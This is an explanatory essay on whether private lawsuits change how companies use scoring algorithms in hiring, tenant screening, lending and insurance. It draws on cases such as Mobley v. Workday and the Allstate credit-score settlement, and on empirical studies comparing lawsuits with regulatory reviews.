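# Does private litigation change how companies use algorithmic systems?

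## How a lawsuit can change a company's software, and how to tell

Companies use software to score applicants for jobs, apartments, loans and insurance, and use the scores to decide whom to accept. In the United States, people who think such a system treated them unlawfully can sue, and for more than twenty years some have. Private litigation means lawsuits by people, companies or groups who say someone harmed them. Public enforcement means lawsuits, investigations and penalties by government agencies and attorneys general. Either can cost a company money. It is harder to find out whether private suits also change the software, and whether the change helps anyone.

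### From a rejection to a settlement

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, a vendor of human-resources software, and that every application failed. He alleges that the insurer Unum rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and that Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose qualifications matched those of the contract role he was already doing there. Both allegations appear in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the July ruling in which the Northern District of California let his suit go ahead.

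Mobley sued Workday, the vendor, rather than suing each employer that rejected him. Workday says that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone, and that its customers choose which features to switch on. The judge let the claim proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that employers had handed part of the hiring decision, including rejections, to Workday's tools. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the US decisions so far as exposing both the company that uses an AI system and the vendor that supplies it to liability. The choice of defendant matters for the software because a settlement with one employer might change only that employer's settings, whereas a vendor could change the product for every customer. Workday has more than 10,000 customers, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen,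 2025), a survey of 15 legal actions.

Mobley's age claim is a disparate impact claim, which rests on a rule's unequal effects, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone at Workday intended them. He does have to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Other suits rest on tort law, which lets people sue over civil wrongs that injure them, such as negligence or the sale of a defective product. Some statutes also set a fixed sum for each violation, called statutory damages, which the company owes even if no one proves the size of the loss.

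After a plaintiff files a complaint, the company usually asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they add up to a plausible legal claim. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and data. Until then, the plaintiff has typically seen one output (a rejection) but not the inputs, the scores or other applicants' results. An outside audit, done by people who don't work for the system's owner, can provide some of this information, often by feeding the system matched cases. This only works where outsiders can submit cases.

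*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) argues that plaintiffs who have the data may be better off challenging an algorithm than a human manager, because an algorithm applies the same criteria to every input and so produces unusually clean statistics. It adds that anyone can rerun the algorithm to test the company's justification or try a less exclusionary version. This argument seems right for a scoring model with fixed weights, but less obviously so for newer systems that can give different answers to the same input.

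A single claim rarely brings in enough money to cover the cost of getting that far, so many of these cases are brought for a group. A class action is one lawsuit that a court decides for everyone in a defined group, except those who leave it. A judge must first allow the case to go forward for the whole group, a decision known as class certification. US age-discrimination claims use a different form, the collective action, which people must choose to join.

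Mobley's age claim took the second form. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the judge followed a two-step procedure. At the first step, a plaintiff needs only substantial allegations that one policy affected the whole group, and if the plaintiff wins, the court only sends notices inviting people to join. After discovery, the company can ask the judge to break up the group, and the judge then examines the evidence much more closely. Mobley cleared the first step because all the applicants had faced the same software. Employers gave its ratings different weight, and applicants had different qualifications, but whether the system disadvantages people over forty has one answer for all of them. Workday objected that the group might run to hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that the group was large because the alleged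 discrimination was widespread, and that its size was no reason to withhold notice.

Few suits reach a verdict. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* puts the US settlement rate at around two-thirds and cites a trial rate of about one percent; judges dispose of many of the rest on motions. Lawsuits are also slow. Among securities class actions that settled in 2025, the median case took 3.5 years from filing to the settlement hearing, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements*. Suits over algorithms may be faster or slower, but a vendor can replace a model several times in three years, so the parties may end up arguing about a version that no one uses.

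### Five routes from a suit to the software

A lawsuit can change a company's software most directly through injunctive relief, the part of a judgment or settlement that requires a company to do something or stop doing it. A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as an order, so the plaintiffs can ask the judge to enforce it. Because trials are so rare, most such terms are negotiated. Chien and colleagues record that SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, agreed in 2024 to modify its scoring and pay $2.28 million. In an October 2021 filing that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reproduces, Facebook warned investors that its lawsuits could lead to large payments or to "undesirable changes to our products or business practices". Lawyers write such warnings by habit, so this one is weak evidence of fear, but it shows that the company distinguished between the two outcomes.

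The second route is the expected cost of future suits, which can influence even companies that nobody has sued yet. In an invented example, a screening tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people in a year, and each loses $800, for $8 million of harm. Fixing the tool would cost $1 million. Most people never learn why they were rejected, so the example assumes a 5% chance of a successful suit. It also assumes that the company would pay 15% of the harm if a suit succeeded, since settlements are compromises. The expected payment is then 5% of 15% of $8 million, or $60,000, so a company that considers only money will not fix the tool.

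If a statute instead sets damages at $5,000 a person, the total claim rises to $50 million. The case also becomes easier to bring for a group, because nobody has to prove an individual loss, so the chance of success rises to, say, 30%. If the payout stays at 15% of the claim, the expected payment is $2.25 million, and the fix pays for itself twice over.

A better chance of success wouldn't have justified the fix without the larger damages. At $800 a person, a 30% chance gives an expected payment of only $360,000. Even a certain loss would cost $1.2 million, so the company would have to put its odds of losing above 83% for the fix to make financial sense. With statutory damages, the threshold falls to about 13%.

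Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability, because that chance weakens deterrence. In the first version of the example, a successful suit would have to pay twenty times the harm for the company to face the full $8 million in expectation, but it pays only 15% of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell also doubted that punitive damages punish the culpable employees, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead.

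This calculation leaves out legal fees, staff time and bad press, all of which give a company more reason to fix the tool. But managers may not make this kind of calculation at all. Dougal, Griffin and Hutton (2024) studied more than 36,000 federal workplace-discrimination suits against US public corporations between 1992 and 2018. Shareholder value fell by about $1 million around the typical suit, and by less for persistent offenders. They concluded that how often discrimination happens depends largely on employees' cultural norms and much less on the firm's economic environment. A class action over a shared tool could cost far more than the typical workplace suit, but these findings are a reason to doubt that the threat of a suit has much effect by itself.

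The third way a lawsuit can change software is through the facts that come out in discovery. Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, compares discovery to the subpoena power of an agency like the Securities and Exchange Commission. He argues that where Congress relies on private plaintiffs to enforce a statute, discovery does part of a regulator's job by influencing how companies run internal investigations and structure their operations, and by giving regulators material for new rules. For a scoring system, the revealing records would include validation tests, complaint logs, and emails about who kept getting low scores.

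The effect of this route depends on who can read the court records. In *[Sealed Document]* (2026), Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues analyzed docket data from more than 2 million federal civil cases and found that judges granted at least 90% of motions to seal court records. The law requires a compelling reason and specific findings. But of the more than 600 orders the researchers read, half didn't cite the governing standard, and most of those that cited one cited the wrong one. About three-quarters of the requests they identified had neither open opposition nor express joint support, so usually nobody was arguing for public access. Their opening example is a Remington rifle that fired and killed nine-year-old Gus Barber in 2000. A federal court in Montana had already sealed evidence from an earlier family's suit that Remington knew of the defect.

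The same thing happens earlier in a case, when the parties agree to keep discovery material confidential. Federal judges approve 95 to 97 percent of these agreed confidentiality orders, according to *Transparency in Litigation*, from the Rhode Center, a Stanford institute that studies the legal profession. So a company may learn something about its software from a suit without the next plaintiff finding out.

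The fourth route is precedent. The July 2024 ruling in Mobley's case showed vendors of hiring software that a court might treat their software as part of the hiring decision. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and it takes an appeals court to settle the point for a whole region. A settlement sets no precedent, which gives a vendor with thousands of customers a good reason to settle before an unfavorable ruling.

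Finally, a case can prompt new law, whether or not the plaintiff wins. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organizations come to drop algorithmic systems, includes systems that ended because a legislature or city council wrote a new rule. It is hard to tell how much a lawsuit contributed to such a rule. Chien and colleagues trace recent state and city AI laws in part to published reports about biased hiring, tenant-screening and healthcare tools, and lawsuits and news stories about the same tool often contribute to each other.

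### Six questions to ask of any suit

A suit that ends in a payment and one that ends in better software can look identical in a press release. Six questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the company only pay? The settlement or judgment shows whether there is any injunctive relief in it.
2. Did it promise changes? Look in the same document for how specific the terms are, who checks them, and when they expire.
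3. Did it make them? This takes a monitor's report, an outside audit, or records of what went into the old version and the new one.
4. Did outcomes improve? Compare approvals, prices or error rates for the affected group before and after, and set them against those of similar companies that nobody sued.
5. Did the change outlast the agreement? Take the same measurements once the terms have expired.
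6. Did other companies follow? Take them again at competitors, and look for changes in their products and published policies.

The second and third questions are separate because organizations can respond to a challenge in many ways without changing anything. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) sorts responses to disputes over AI into categories that include denying responsibility, avoiding scrutiny, making strategic concessions while delaying, and purely symbolic gestures. A real change tends to leave technical traces. *The Fall of an Algorithm* describes a change that an outsider can check, in which the company behind a hospital algorithm released a second version with completely different inputs and a different target variable, and recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

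The last three questions are hard to answer well because companies keep most of the necessary data to themselves. Mortgage lending is one of the exceptions, because US law requires lenders to report their data. In *Enforcing Fair Lending*, Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026) collected the fair-lending legal actions from 1991 to 2023 and found that after lenders settled claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, they cut their denial rates for Black applicants significantly, by enough to offset the earlier racial gap. Similar evidence would be useful for hiring or tenant-screening software. But the study covers government actions as well as private ones, so it can't show what private suits achieve alone.

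### Why cause is hard to establish

Even if a company settles a lawsuit, rewrites its model, and then rejects fewer people from the group that sued, the lawsuit may not be the reason.

One problem is that the suits on record are a peculiar sample. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so the companies that end up in court are the ones whose problems were easiest to see, and those may also be the companies likeliest to fix them anyway. Selection continues after filing. In the model that Klerman and Lee review, which George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984, a case goes to trial only if

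P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

Here P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, C and S are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement, and J is the sum at stake. If $10 million is at stake and a trial costs $2 million more than a settlement (invented figures again), the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's. The two sides seldom disagree by that much about a clear case, so in the model clear cases settle and doubtful ones go to trial.

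Some evidence suggests that valid claims are less likely to go to trial. In a study of medical malpractice files that Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test, 10% of claims involving a real medical error went to trial, against 23% of claims without one. But Klerman's own study of thirteenth-century private prosecutions found the opposite pattern, with defendants guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. Researchers therefore can't correct for selection by assuming that it always favors the same kind of case. For algorithm cases, *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart 2026) lists five possible selection mechanisms.

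Agencies often act at the same time as private plaintiffs, which makes it harder to tell what a lawsuit changed. Facebook settled private suits over its advertising in 2019, the same year the federal housing department charged it with discrimination. In June 2022 the Justice Department brought and settled its own case. The private settlement had dealt with some of the same conduct but not all of it, according to Orrick's *DOJ Settles Claims of Algorithmic Bias* (2022). A 2023 measurement of who saw Facebook's housing ads would therefore have reflected the combined effect of the private settlement, the housing department's charge and the Justice Department's case. Agencies also support private suits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class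 Action* (2025).

Class settlements need a judge's approval, so their terms are usually public, but an individual can settle by private contract and leave no public record of the terms. The Rhode Center's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) says that academics don't know how many claims settle with non-disclosure terms, or what those terms typically say. These agreements may include some of the most useful changes to software, or no changes at all. Companies don't seem to need secrecy to settle, however. In 2018, California banned non-disclosure terms covering the facts of sexual-assault, sexual-harassment and workplace-discrimination claims. Researchers compared more than 250,000 Los Angeles filings from before and after the ban and found that litigation looked much the same, though the ban doesn't cover disputes over matters such as a refused loan.

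Companies also change products for their own reasons. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, organizations chose to end most of the abandoned systems they had built or used. The systems ended by courts or executive enforcement took significantly longer to end, several years in some cases. This could mean that lawsuits are mostly unnecessary, or that some organizations dropped their systems early because they expected to be sued. Their public statements often cited the harm the system did, but a company has little reason to say publicly that it acted on legal advice.

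Comparing sued companies with similar ones that nobody sued, as in the fourth question, helps but can still mislead. The comparison understates a lawsuit's effect if fear of a suit or a new precedent leads the unsued companies to improve too, and overstates it if the sued companies were going to improve anyway. A researcher can partly address this by splitting the unsued companies into those that had reason to worry, such as direct competitors in the same city, and those that didn't, and checking whether the first group improved.

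## What studies of earlier lawsuits found, 1990s to 2010s

Supporters of class actions argue that lawsuits make up for weak agencies. Members of Congress drafting the Civil Rights Act of 1964 first planned a commission on job discrimination that could issue binding orders, but after bargaining, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could do little more than investigate complaints. Title VII, the part of the Act on employment, came to rely heavily on lawsuits by employees. In theory, lawyers hoping for fees do work that government inspectors would otherwise do, and companies that have not been sued behave better because they could be next. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (2020) describes class actions under Title VII as a primary means of changing practices such as segregated job assignments and unequal pay.

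Opponents think class actions mostly pay lawyers. They argue that lawyers bring weak claims along with strong ones, companies settle both to end the lawsuits, and class members get little.

For a long time neither side had much data. Courts don't generally track class actions, and often only the lawyers involved know how a settlement turned out, according to *Anatomy of an Insurance Class Action* by RAND, a US research institute. To study the insurance industry, RAND had to survey insurers, and 57 of them supplied details of 748 class actions. For another study, its researchers searched databases for references to class actions, removed duplicates, and interviewed more than 50 people at 34 firms and organizations, according to the Federalist Society's *The Rand Institute's Class Action Study*.

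Job discrimination, like mortgage lending, is easier to study because of a reporting rule. Since 1966, larger US employers have had to tell the EEOC each year how many men and women of each race they employ in each broad type of job, so researchers can check whether a company's workforce changed after a lawsuit.

### Whether the money deters

Hensler and colleagues (2000), in *Class Action Dilemmas*, closely followed ten class actions for RAND, six over consumer complaints and four over injuries or damaged property. In most of them, the company changed the disputed product or practice, though the suit wasn't always clearly the reason. In some, the lawyers collected more than the class members. Ten cases are too few to show how often either outcome occurs.

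Selmi (2003), in *The Price of Discrimination*, studied how share prices responded to discrimination class actions and found that prices barely moved when plaintiffs filed the suits or when companies settled them. Damages were substantial but generally too small to affect a large corporation, so Selmi thought them unlikely to deter discrimination sufficiently. Settlements also often changed little inside the company. Selmi concluded that these class actions had become something like private tort claims, with little public oversight, and proposed higher damages and public monitoring of settlements.

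More recent work also suggests that the money deters little. Dougal, Griffin and Hutton had already estimated that federal workplace discrimination suits cost shareholders little, and they studied these suits again in *Workplace discrimination lawsuits against U.S. public corporations* (2026). About 73% of the 11,331 public companies in their data never faced such a suit. The 100 companies with the most suits drew about 49% of the total but had only about 24% of the employees. Lasting differences between companies accounted for about 56% of the variation in suits, and differences between chief executives accounted for about 7%.

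If one suit changed a company's behavior for good, the same companies shouldn't recur this often. But the pattern is only indirect evidence, because Dougal and colleagues count allegations, and some employers may be sued more often because their workers find lawyers more easily. The data also can't show how the repeat defendants would have behaved if nobody could sue them.

Congress strengthened several earlier discrimination laws with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An analysis published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the act had no large effect on protected workers' employment or average wages. It did find subtle changes in employers' behavior, mostly consistent with protected workers having become more expensive to fire.

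Product-safety research is no more encouraging, though it measures different things. Steven Garber and John Adams's *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (1998) found little sign that jury verdicts in defective-vehicle cases hurt car makers' sales or share prices. Customers and investors seem to have done little to punish the companies, but the verdicts could still have affected vehicle design because the companies had to pay the damages.

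Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied a 1994 act of Congress that ended most suits against the makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. After the law passed, the chance of an accident fell by around 14%. Helland and Tabarrok attributed this largely to owners and pilots, who took more care because they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer. For instance, they flew less at night and retired older planes. The study is a good reason not to assume that more liability always means more safety. But it applies poorly to scoring software, because a rejected tenant has no similar precautions to take.

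### Lawsuits compared with inspections

The strongest evidence that lawsuits can change companies comes from the EEOC's workforce reports. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, reviewed the earlier studies and added their own. In one of those earlier studies, Jonathan Leonard compared reports from 1966 and 1978 and found larger gains in Black employment in the industries and states with more class actions per company. The gains were largest for Black women and in professional and managerial jobs.

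John Donohue and Peter Siegelman argued in 1991 that employment discrimination suits had become more common and less effective over time. Early suits had ended the worst practices, even at companies that were not sued themselves. Later suits were increasingly about firing, which gave employers a reason not to hire the people most likely to sue if fired.

Kalev and Dobbin compared lawsuits with compliance reviews, in which Labor Department officials inspect a federal contractor's hiring and promotion practices and ask for changes. The officials could not sue, but they could bar a company from government contracts. Kalev and Dobbin surveyed managers about past suits and reviews, then matched the answers to the workplaces' reports for 1971 to 2002. This gave them usable data on 814 workplaces, with a median of 23 years each. They compared each workplace with itself over time, adjusting for national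 trends and for changes in factors such as its size and labor pool.

The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. These odds are the group's share of management jobs divided by everyone else's share. The percentages are converted from Kalev and Dobbin's coefficients.

| Event | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review in the 1970s, effect in the 1990s | +37% | +30% | +24% |
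| First review in the 1980s, effect in the 1990s | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| First lawsuit in the 1980s, effect in the 1990s | +6% | −7% | −11% |
| Each lawsuit, counting the first | +1.7% | +2.3% | +2.5% |

In a workplace where white women held 15% of management jobs (the median), a first review in the 1970s raised their share by about 4 percentage points on average over the following decades. A first review in the 1980s raised it by about 1 point.

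A single lawsuit did much less. A first suit in the 1970s had no detectable effect beyond adding one to the running count. White women gained after a first suit in the 1980s, but by the 1990s about half of that gain had gone, and Black men and women were doing worse than before. Further suits helped. The effects in the last two rows add together, so a workplace first sued in the 1980s needed about five suits before the estimate for Black men in the 1990s returned to zero. The median workplace with any suits had six.

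The lawsuit figures are less reliable than the review figures. Among managers who reported suits, 32% couldn't date the first one, and Kalev and Dobbin had to assume that later ones came at regular intervals. A workplace with more Black managers also has more people who could sue over how it treats Black managers, so some of the apparent benefit of repeated suits may arise because having more Black managers leads to more suits. Kalev and Dobbin checked for this kind of problem by looking for changes in the years before the first suit. They found none, but that doesn't rule out the problem for the fifth or sixth suit.

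The survey didn't separate private suits from the EEOC's own, either. Private individuals probably brought most of the suits, since *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization? (2010)*, a study of federal filings from 1988 to 2003, describes job-discrimination litigation as overwhelmingly individual. So the estimates reflect single disputes more than class actions that rewrite a hiring policy.

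Kalev and Dobbin think the reviews had lasting effects because inspectors in the 1970s made companies change their routines, which then continued without further pressure, while a lawsuit only gives managers a reason to be careful for a while. This seems plausible, but the 1970s reviews also came with the threat of losing government contracts, which could cost a company far more than a typical settlement.

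The events of the 1980s fit either explanation. The Reagan administration carried out more reviews with half the staff and imposed fewer penalties. It barred four contractors in fiscal years 1981 to 1985, compared with thirteen in 1977 to 1980. The number of people who received back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986. New reviews in this period did much less for women and Black men in management. Lawsuits held steadier across administrations, which is an argument for private litigation, since a president can cut an agency's inspectors much faster than replace the country's judges.

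### What the settlement requires, and of whom

Kalev and Dobbin counted suits without looking at how each one ended. *Mandating Change* (Hirsh and Cha, 2017) compared the policy changes that courts required in about 500 high-profile discrimination suits, resolved in federal court between 1996 and 2008, with later changes in who held management jobs. White women, Black women and Black men all gained management jobs when courts required specific recruitment, hiring or promotion plans and monitoring of those plans. Policies meant to reduce bias helped only white women. Managerial diversity fell when the required changes aimed to make employees more aware of their rights. The largest payouts didn't increase managerial diversity, and sometimes seemed to reduce it.

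A second study by Hirsh and Cha, *For Law and Markets* (2018), found gains after settlements and verdicts that lowered the company's share price, drew national press coverage or required policy changes. Costly payouts were again followed by no gains, or by losses. This seems to conflict with Selmi's finding that share prices barely move, but both could be true if most suits don't alarm investors and the few that do also alarm managers.

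These comparisons suggest that the answer to the first of the six questions, whether the company only paid, is a good predictor of the answers to the other five, but they don't quite prove it. Plaintiffs with strong evidence can bargain for specific terms, and a company facing strong evidence may have more obvious problems to fix, so some of the changes attributed to the terms may be due to the facts of the case.

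In *Under the Radar*, Knight, Dobbin and Kalev (2022) examined which companies changed after a lawsuit, following 632 firms that the EEOC had sued and won some relief from, mostly through consent decrees. The EEOC is a public agency that picks cases it thinks have merit, so private suits may well do worse. In the largest quarter of firms, those with more than about 18,000 employees, every non-white group's share of management jobs grew after the suit. The middle half of firms showed no significant change. In the smallest quarter, with roughly 65 to 700 employees, the shares held by Black men, Hispanic women and Asian American women fell.

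Even in the largest firms, the gains came mostly at headquarters. Black women's share of managers rose from 1.8% to 3.1% there and from 3.0% to 3.2% at the firms' other sites. Knight and colleagues' explanation is that regulators, investors and reporters watch big companies and their head offices, while managers elsewhere can resist more freely. They cite interviews by Ellen Berrey and colleagues in which employers tended to blame the plaintiff or the plaintiff's lawyer, and one defense lawyer described clients whose goal was to keep doing business as they wanted.

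Knight and colleagues disagree with Hirsh and Cha about how much the specific terms of a settlement matter. At the headquarters of the largest firms, Knight and colleagues found similar gains whether or not a settlement required money or policy changes. But they found only 48 suits without such requirements, and at the other sites people of color gained only where the settlement did require money or changes. The terms may matter most at sites that outsiders don't watch.

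Sheryl Skaggs's research, summarized by Kalev and Dobbin, covers both supermarkets that faced discrimination suits and their competitors. In federal court districts that Skaggs classed as progressive, the sued supermarkets moved more women and Latinos, but not African Americans, into management between 1983 and 1998. Their competitors also promoted more women. After a settlement or award, the share of women in management fell at the defendants, and the shares of women and African Americans fell at the competitors. Pressure may be greatest while a case is open, so measuring only up to the settlement would overstate the suit's effect.

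### Procedures that judges accept as compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, gave a less hopeful account of what companies learn from lawsuits, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination but doesn't spell out what employers must do. Dobbin and Kalev (2021) note that firms changed little at first. Personnel managers and lawyers then devised measures that looked fair, such as written policies, grievance offices and training, and other companies copied them. When employees sued, the company's lawyers pointed to these measures. Judges at first only mentioned them, later treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually tended to infer that a company with the right measures had treated people fairly, without asking whether the measures worked. On this account, companies largely determine what courts accept as compliance with the law.

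Harassment law gives the clearest example. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some harassment claims. Employers could use it if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the company's complaint procedure, so having a procedure became part of the defense.

Some of Kalev and Dobbin's results support Edelman, because they show that some visible measures did not help the people they were meant to protect. After a workplace set up a civil rights grievance procedure, the odds of finding Black men in management fell by about 6%, and the odds for Black women fell by about 3%. Each additional diversity program raised the odds for white women and Black women by 5% or 6%, but did not raise them for Black men.

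Kalev and Dobbin argued that enforcement is not merely ceremonial, because the lawsuits and reviews in their data changed who held management jobs. Their result rules out the strongest version of Edelman's argument, that companies' responses are purely symbolic. It doesn't rule out the more specific claim that judges accept weak evidence of compliance, and when they do, companies lose much of their reason to adopt measures that work. The headquarters result fits both positions, because the change in management was real, but most of the new managers worked where outsiders were likely to look.

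Settlements can lead to the same problem. In a report submitted to the Supreme Court in the sex-discrimination case against Walmart, the Institute for Women's Policy Research found that about two-thirds of the previous decade's class settlements over job discrimination had required objective and transparent criteria for assignments and promotions. A scoring program can seem like an easy way to meet the objectivity requirement because it applies the same rule to everyone, but that rule can still reject one group far more often, and applicants may have no way to see it.

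### What this predicts for software

Most of these suits concern people who already had the job. Of the complaints Dougal and colleagues read, half involved a termination and only 3% concerned hiring. Donohue and Siegelman's explanation of why suits became less effective may therefore not apply to hiring tools. Rejected applicants bring the suits over those tools, so an employer that turned away more people from the group that sued would increase its risk. The older studies may be too pessimistic about algorithms in this respect, though an employer could still respond by dropping the tool and going back to human managers, whose decisions are harder to challenge with statistics.

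Visibility probably matters as much for software as it did for personnel offices. A company that newspapers cover every week has reason to be seen fixing its system. A vendor that sells scores to landlords, and that few renters have heard of, is more like the small firms in Knight and colleagues' data. If renters don't know the vendor exists, it is also less likely to face the repeated suits that seemed to help in Kalev and Dobbin's data.

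Edelman's argument is a reason to watch for a new set of accepted procedures, such as a fairness policy, a bias audit that the vendor pays for, or a person who nominally reviews each score. Any of these could be useful, but it would be a warning sign if a judge counted an audit in the company's favor without asking what it found.

Software differs most from personnel offices in how a change spreads. Knight and colleagues note that managers away from headquarters are less likely to know what a new company policy contains, or even that it exists. The largest firms in their data averaged about 300 sites each, so a policy could go unnoticed in many places. But when a vendor changes the weights in a shared model, the next score changes at all of those sites.

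A change to software is also easy to undo. If Kalev and Dobbin are right, the effects of the 1970s reviews lasted because many people had learned new routines that would have taken effort to stop. Nobody has to unlearn anything when a company restores an old model. Retraining the model on new data may also bring the disparity back unintentionally. So suits over software should produce larger early improvements than suits over managers' decisions, but more of those improvements should disappear when the agreement expires, unless someone keeps testing each new version.

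## Insurance scores, claims software and name matching, 2000 to 2022

In 2006 the insurer Allstate settled a class action by agreeing to replace a scoring formula, but its commitment to use the new one covered only a few years. Other early suits concerned software that valued injuries, a database of doctors' fees and a program that checked customers against a terrorist list. Enough time has passed to see what the companies did after each case ended.

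### Allstate's credit formula

Many insurers use credit reports to price car and home policies. They use a formula to turn details of a customer's borrowing into a score, and charge people with worse scores more. Even when the formula leaves out race, Black and Hispanic customers can pay more on average if their credit histories tend to look worse.

Jose DeHoyos's premium rose 31 percent in a year, though he and his wife had made one claim in 20 years with Allstate, according to Claims Journal (2007). He and five others sued in November 2001 in *DeHoyos v. Allstate Corporation*, alleging discrimination under federal civil rights and fair housing law. Allstate replied that insurance regulation belongs to the states, citing the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which stops general federal laws from overriding state insurance rules. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2003 because Allstate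 hadn't identified any rule in Texas or Florida that required or condoned its insurance scoring, according to Sciacchetano and Binderup (2006).

The two sides then held more than fifty negotiating sessions and reached a settlement, which a Texas federal court approved in *Dehoyos v. Allstate Corp* (2007). According to the ruling, Allstate would introduce and publish a new formula that the plaintiffs' experts had tested. Customers whose credit had suffered because of events such as divorce, illness or unemployment could appeal for a neutral score. Allstate would also spend more on advertising to minority customers, pay for credit education, and pay $50 to $150 to class members whose scores improved enough under the new formula. The formula put less emphasis on retail installment accounts, according to a news report that Consumer Watchdog republished.

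The court thought the plaintiffs might well have lost at trial. Allstate didn't record customers' race, which made intent hard to prove, and it could cite studies, two of them by the Texas insurance department, that found credit data predicted losses. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs would probably have had to show that Allstate had refused an equally accurate formula with less unequal effects. Allstate said no such formula existed when the plaintiffs sued. Chien and colleagues still list finding such alternatives among the main unsolved problems in these cases. The judge heard these arguments at a hearing where both sides wanted the settlement approved, so nobody had much reason to defend the plaintiffs' case. But if the court was roughly right, the settlement changed a formula that a verdict probably would have left unchanged.

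Total payments to the class were small. The class had about 4.76 million members, and because Allstate had no record of who they were, it advertised the settlement in magazines, newspapers and online. By early December 2006 people had asked for 7,976 notice packets and made 6,732 requests to the claim-form page. Even if all of these requests had led to $150 payments, the total would have been $2.2 million, about what the advertising cost. The plaintiffs' lawyers received $11.72 million in fees and costs. Any benefit to the class therefore had to come mainly from lower premiums.

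It is unclear whether prices for minority customers fell, because Allstate's records didn't include race. Protective orders also kept the NAIC from obtaining the evidence from discovery. The new formula needed approval state by state, and Allstate had to keep it for at least two to three years. According to Sciacchetano and Binderup's memo, Allstate could make minor changes during that time. After that, the settlement left it free to choose another formula.

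In a California class action that began in 2015, Allstate customers later alleged that the company used "price optimization", which generally means setting prices by how customers will respond to an increase as well as by risk. Allstate settled for $25 million in 2024, according to Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024). The case suggests that fixing one formula had little effect on the company's general approach to pricing. It doesn't show that Allstate broke the earlier agreement, because the suit relied on California insurance and consumer law.

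At least one rival, Farmers, fought a class action over credit scoring. Patrick Ojo, a Black customer in Texas, brought the suit after Farmers raised his home insurance premium by 9 percent although he had never made a claim (Insurance Journal, 2011). The federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether state law allowed credit scoring with racially unequal effects. The Texas court answered in 2011 that it did, as long as the scoring was race-neutral. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, that gave Farmers the conflicting state rule that Allstate had failed to find in 2003. By 2007 most states regulated and expressly allowed credit scoring in insurance, so other insurers had little reason to copy Allstate's settlement formula.

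### Colossus and the value of an injury

Insurers also used software to decide how much to offer injured people. Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) sold one such program, Colossus, and promoted it as a way to make payments for similar injuries consistent, according to Claims Journal (2005). This aim is reasonable because two adjusters can value the same whiplash injury very differently.

*Low Ball*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America (Romano and Hunter 2012), explains how Colossus worked. An adjuster picked from about 600 injury codes and entered the treatment, the prognosis and any lasting impairment. Each code carried severity points, and the insurer set a dollar value per point for each region. The program then gave the adjuster a dollar range, with the bottom usually 20 percent below the top.

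The insurer set the dollar values, a process called tuning. It could lower them all, so that an injury valued at up to $10,000 was now valued at up to $8,000. It could also leave expensive claims, such as those that went to a jury, out of the sample it used for tuning. Or it could train adjusters to pick milder codes than the medical records supported. An examiner who checked only the tuning would miss this.

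Retuning could lower offers even if no one decided to cut them. Insurers tried to match the top of the range to what they had paid, while pressing adjusters to settle below it. In a hypothetical example, Colossus values an injury at up to $10,000 and adjusters settle such claims for $9,000 on average. Retuning then lowers the top to $9,000. If adjusters again settle 10 percent below the top, the next retuning lowers it to $8,100. Jury verdicts and rising medical costs would push the top up, but only if the insurer kept those claims in the sample it used for retuning.

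Romano had been Allstate's top Colossus expert, but he was writing for a group that campaigns against the practice. The strongest evidence in the report comes from the companies. CSC's director of Colossus services testified that a number of customers had at one time saved an average of about 19 or 19.8 percent. A CSC presentation put "lowers indemnity payouts" first on its list of what the software really did. A saving doesn't prove underpayment, since some earlier payments may have been too generous. But if the software only made payments consistent, it is hard to see how a seller could promise a fixed saving before seeing the claims.

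These records became public through *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, a class action in Miller County, Arkansas. According to FBT Gibbons' *Hensley et al., v. Allstate Insurance, et al* (2010), the suit named more than 500 insurers and sought damages and an order to stop them using such software on claims that customers made under their own cover after accidents with uninsured or underinsured drivers. The suit produced millions of pages of documents, most of which stayed confidential.

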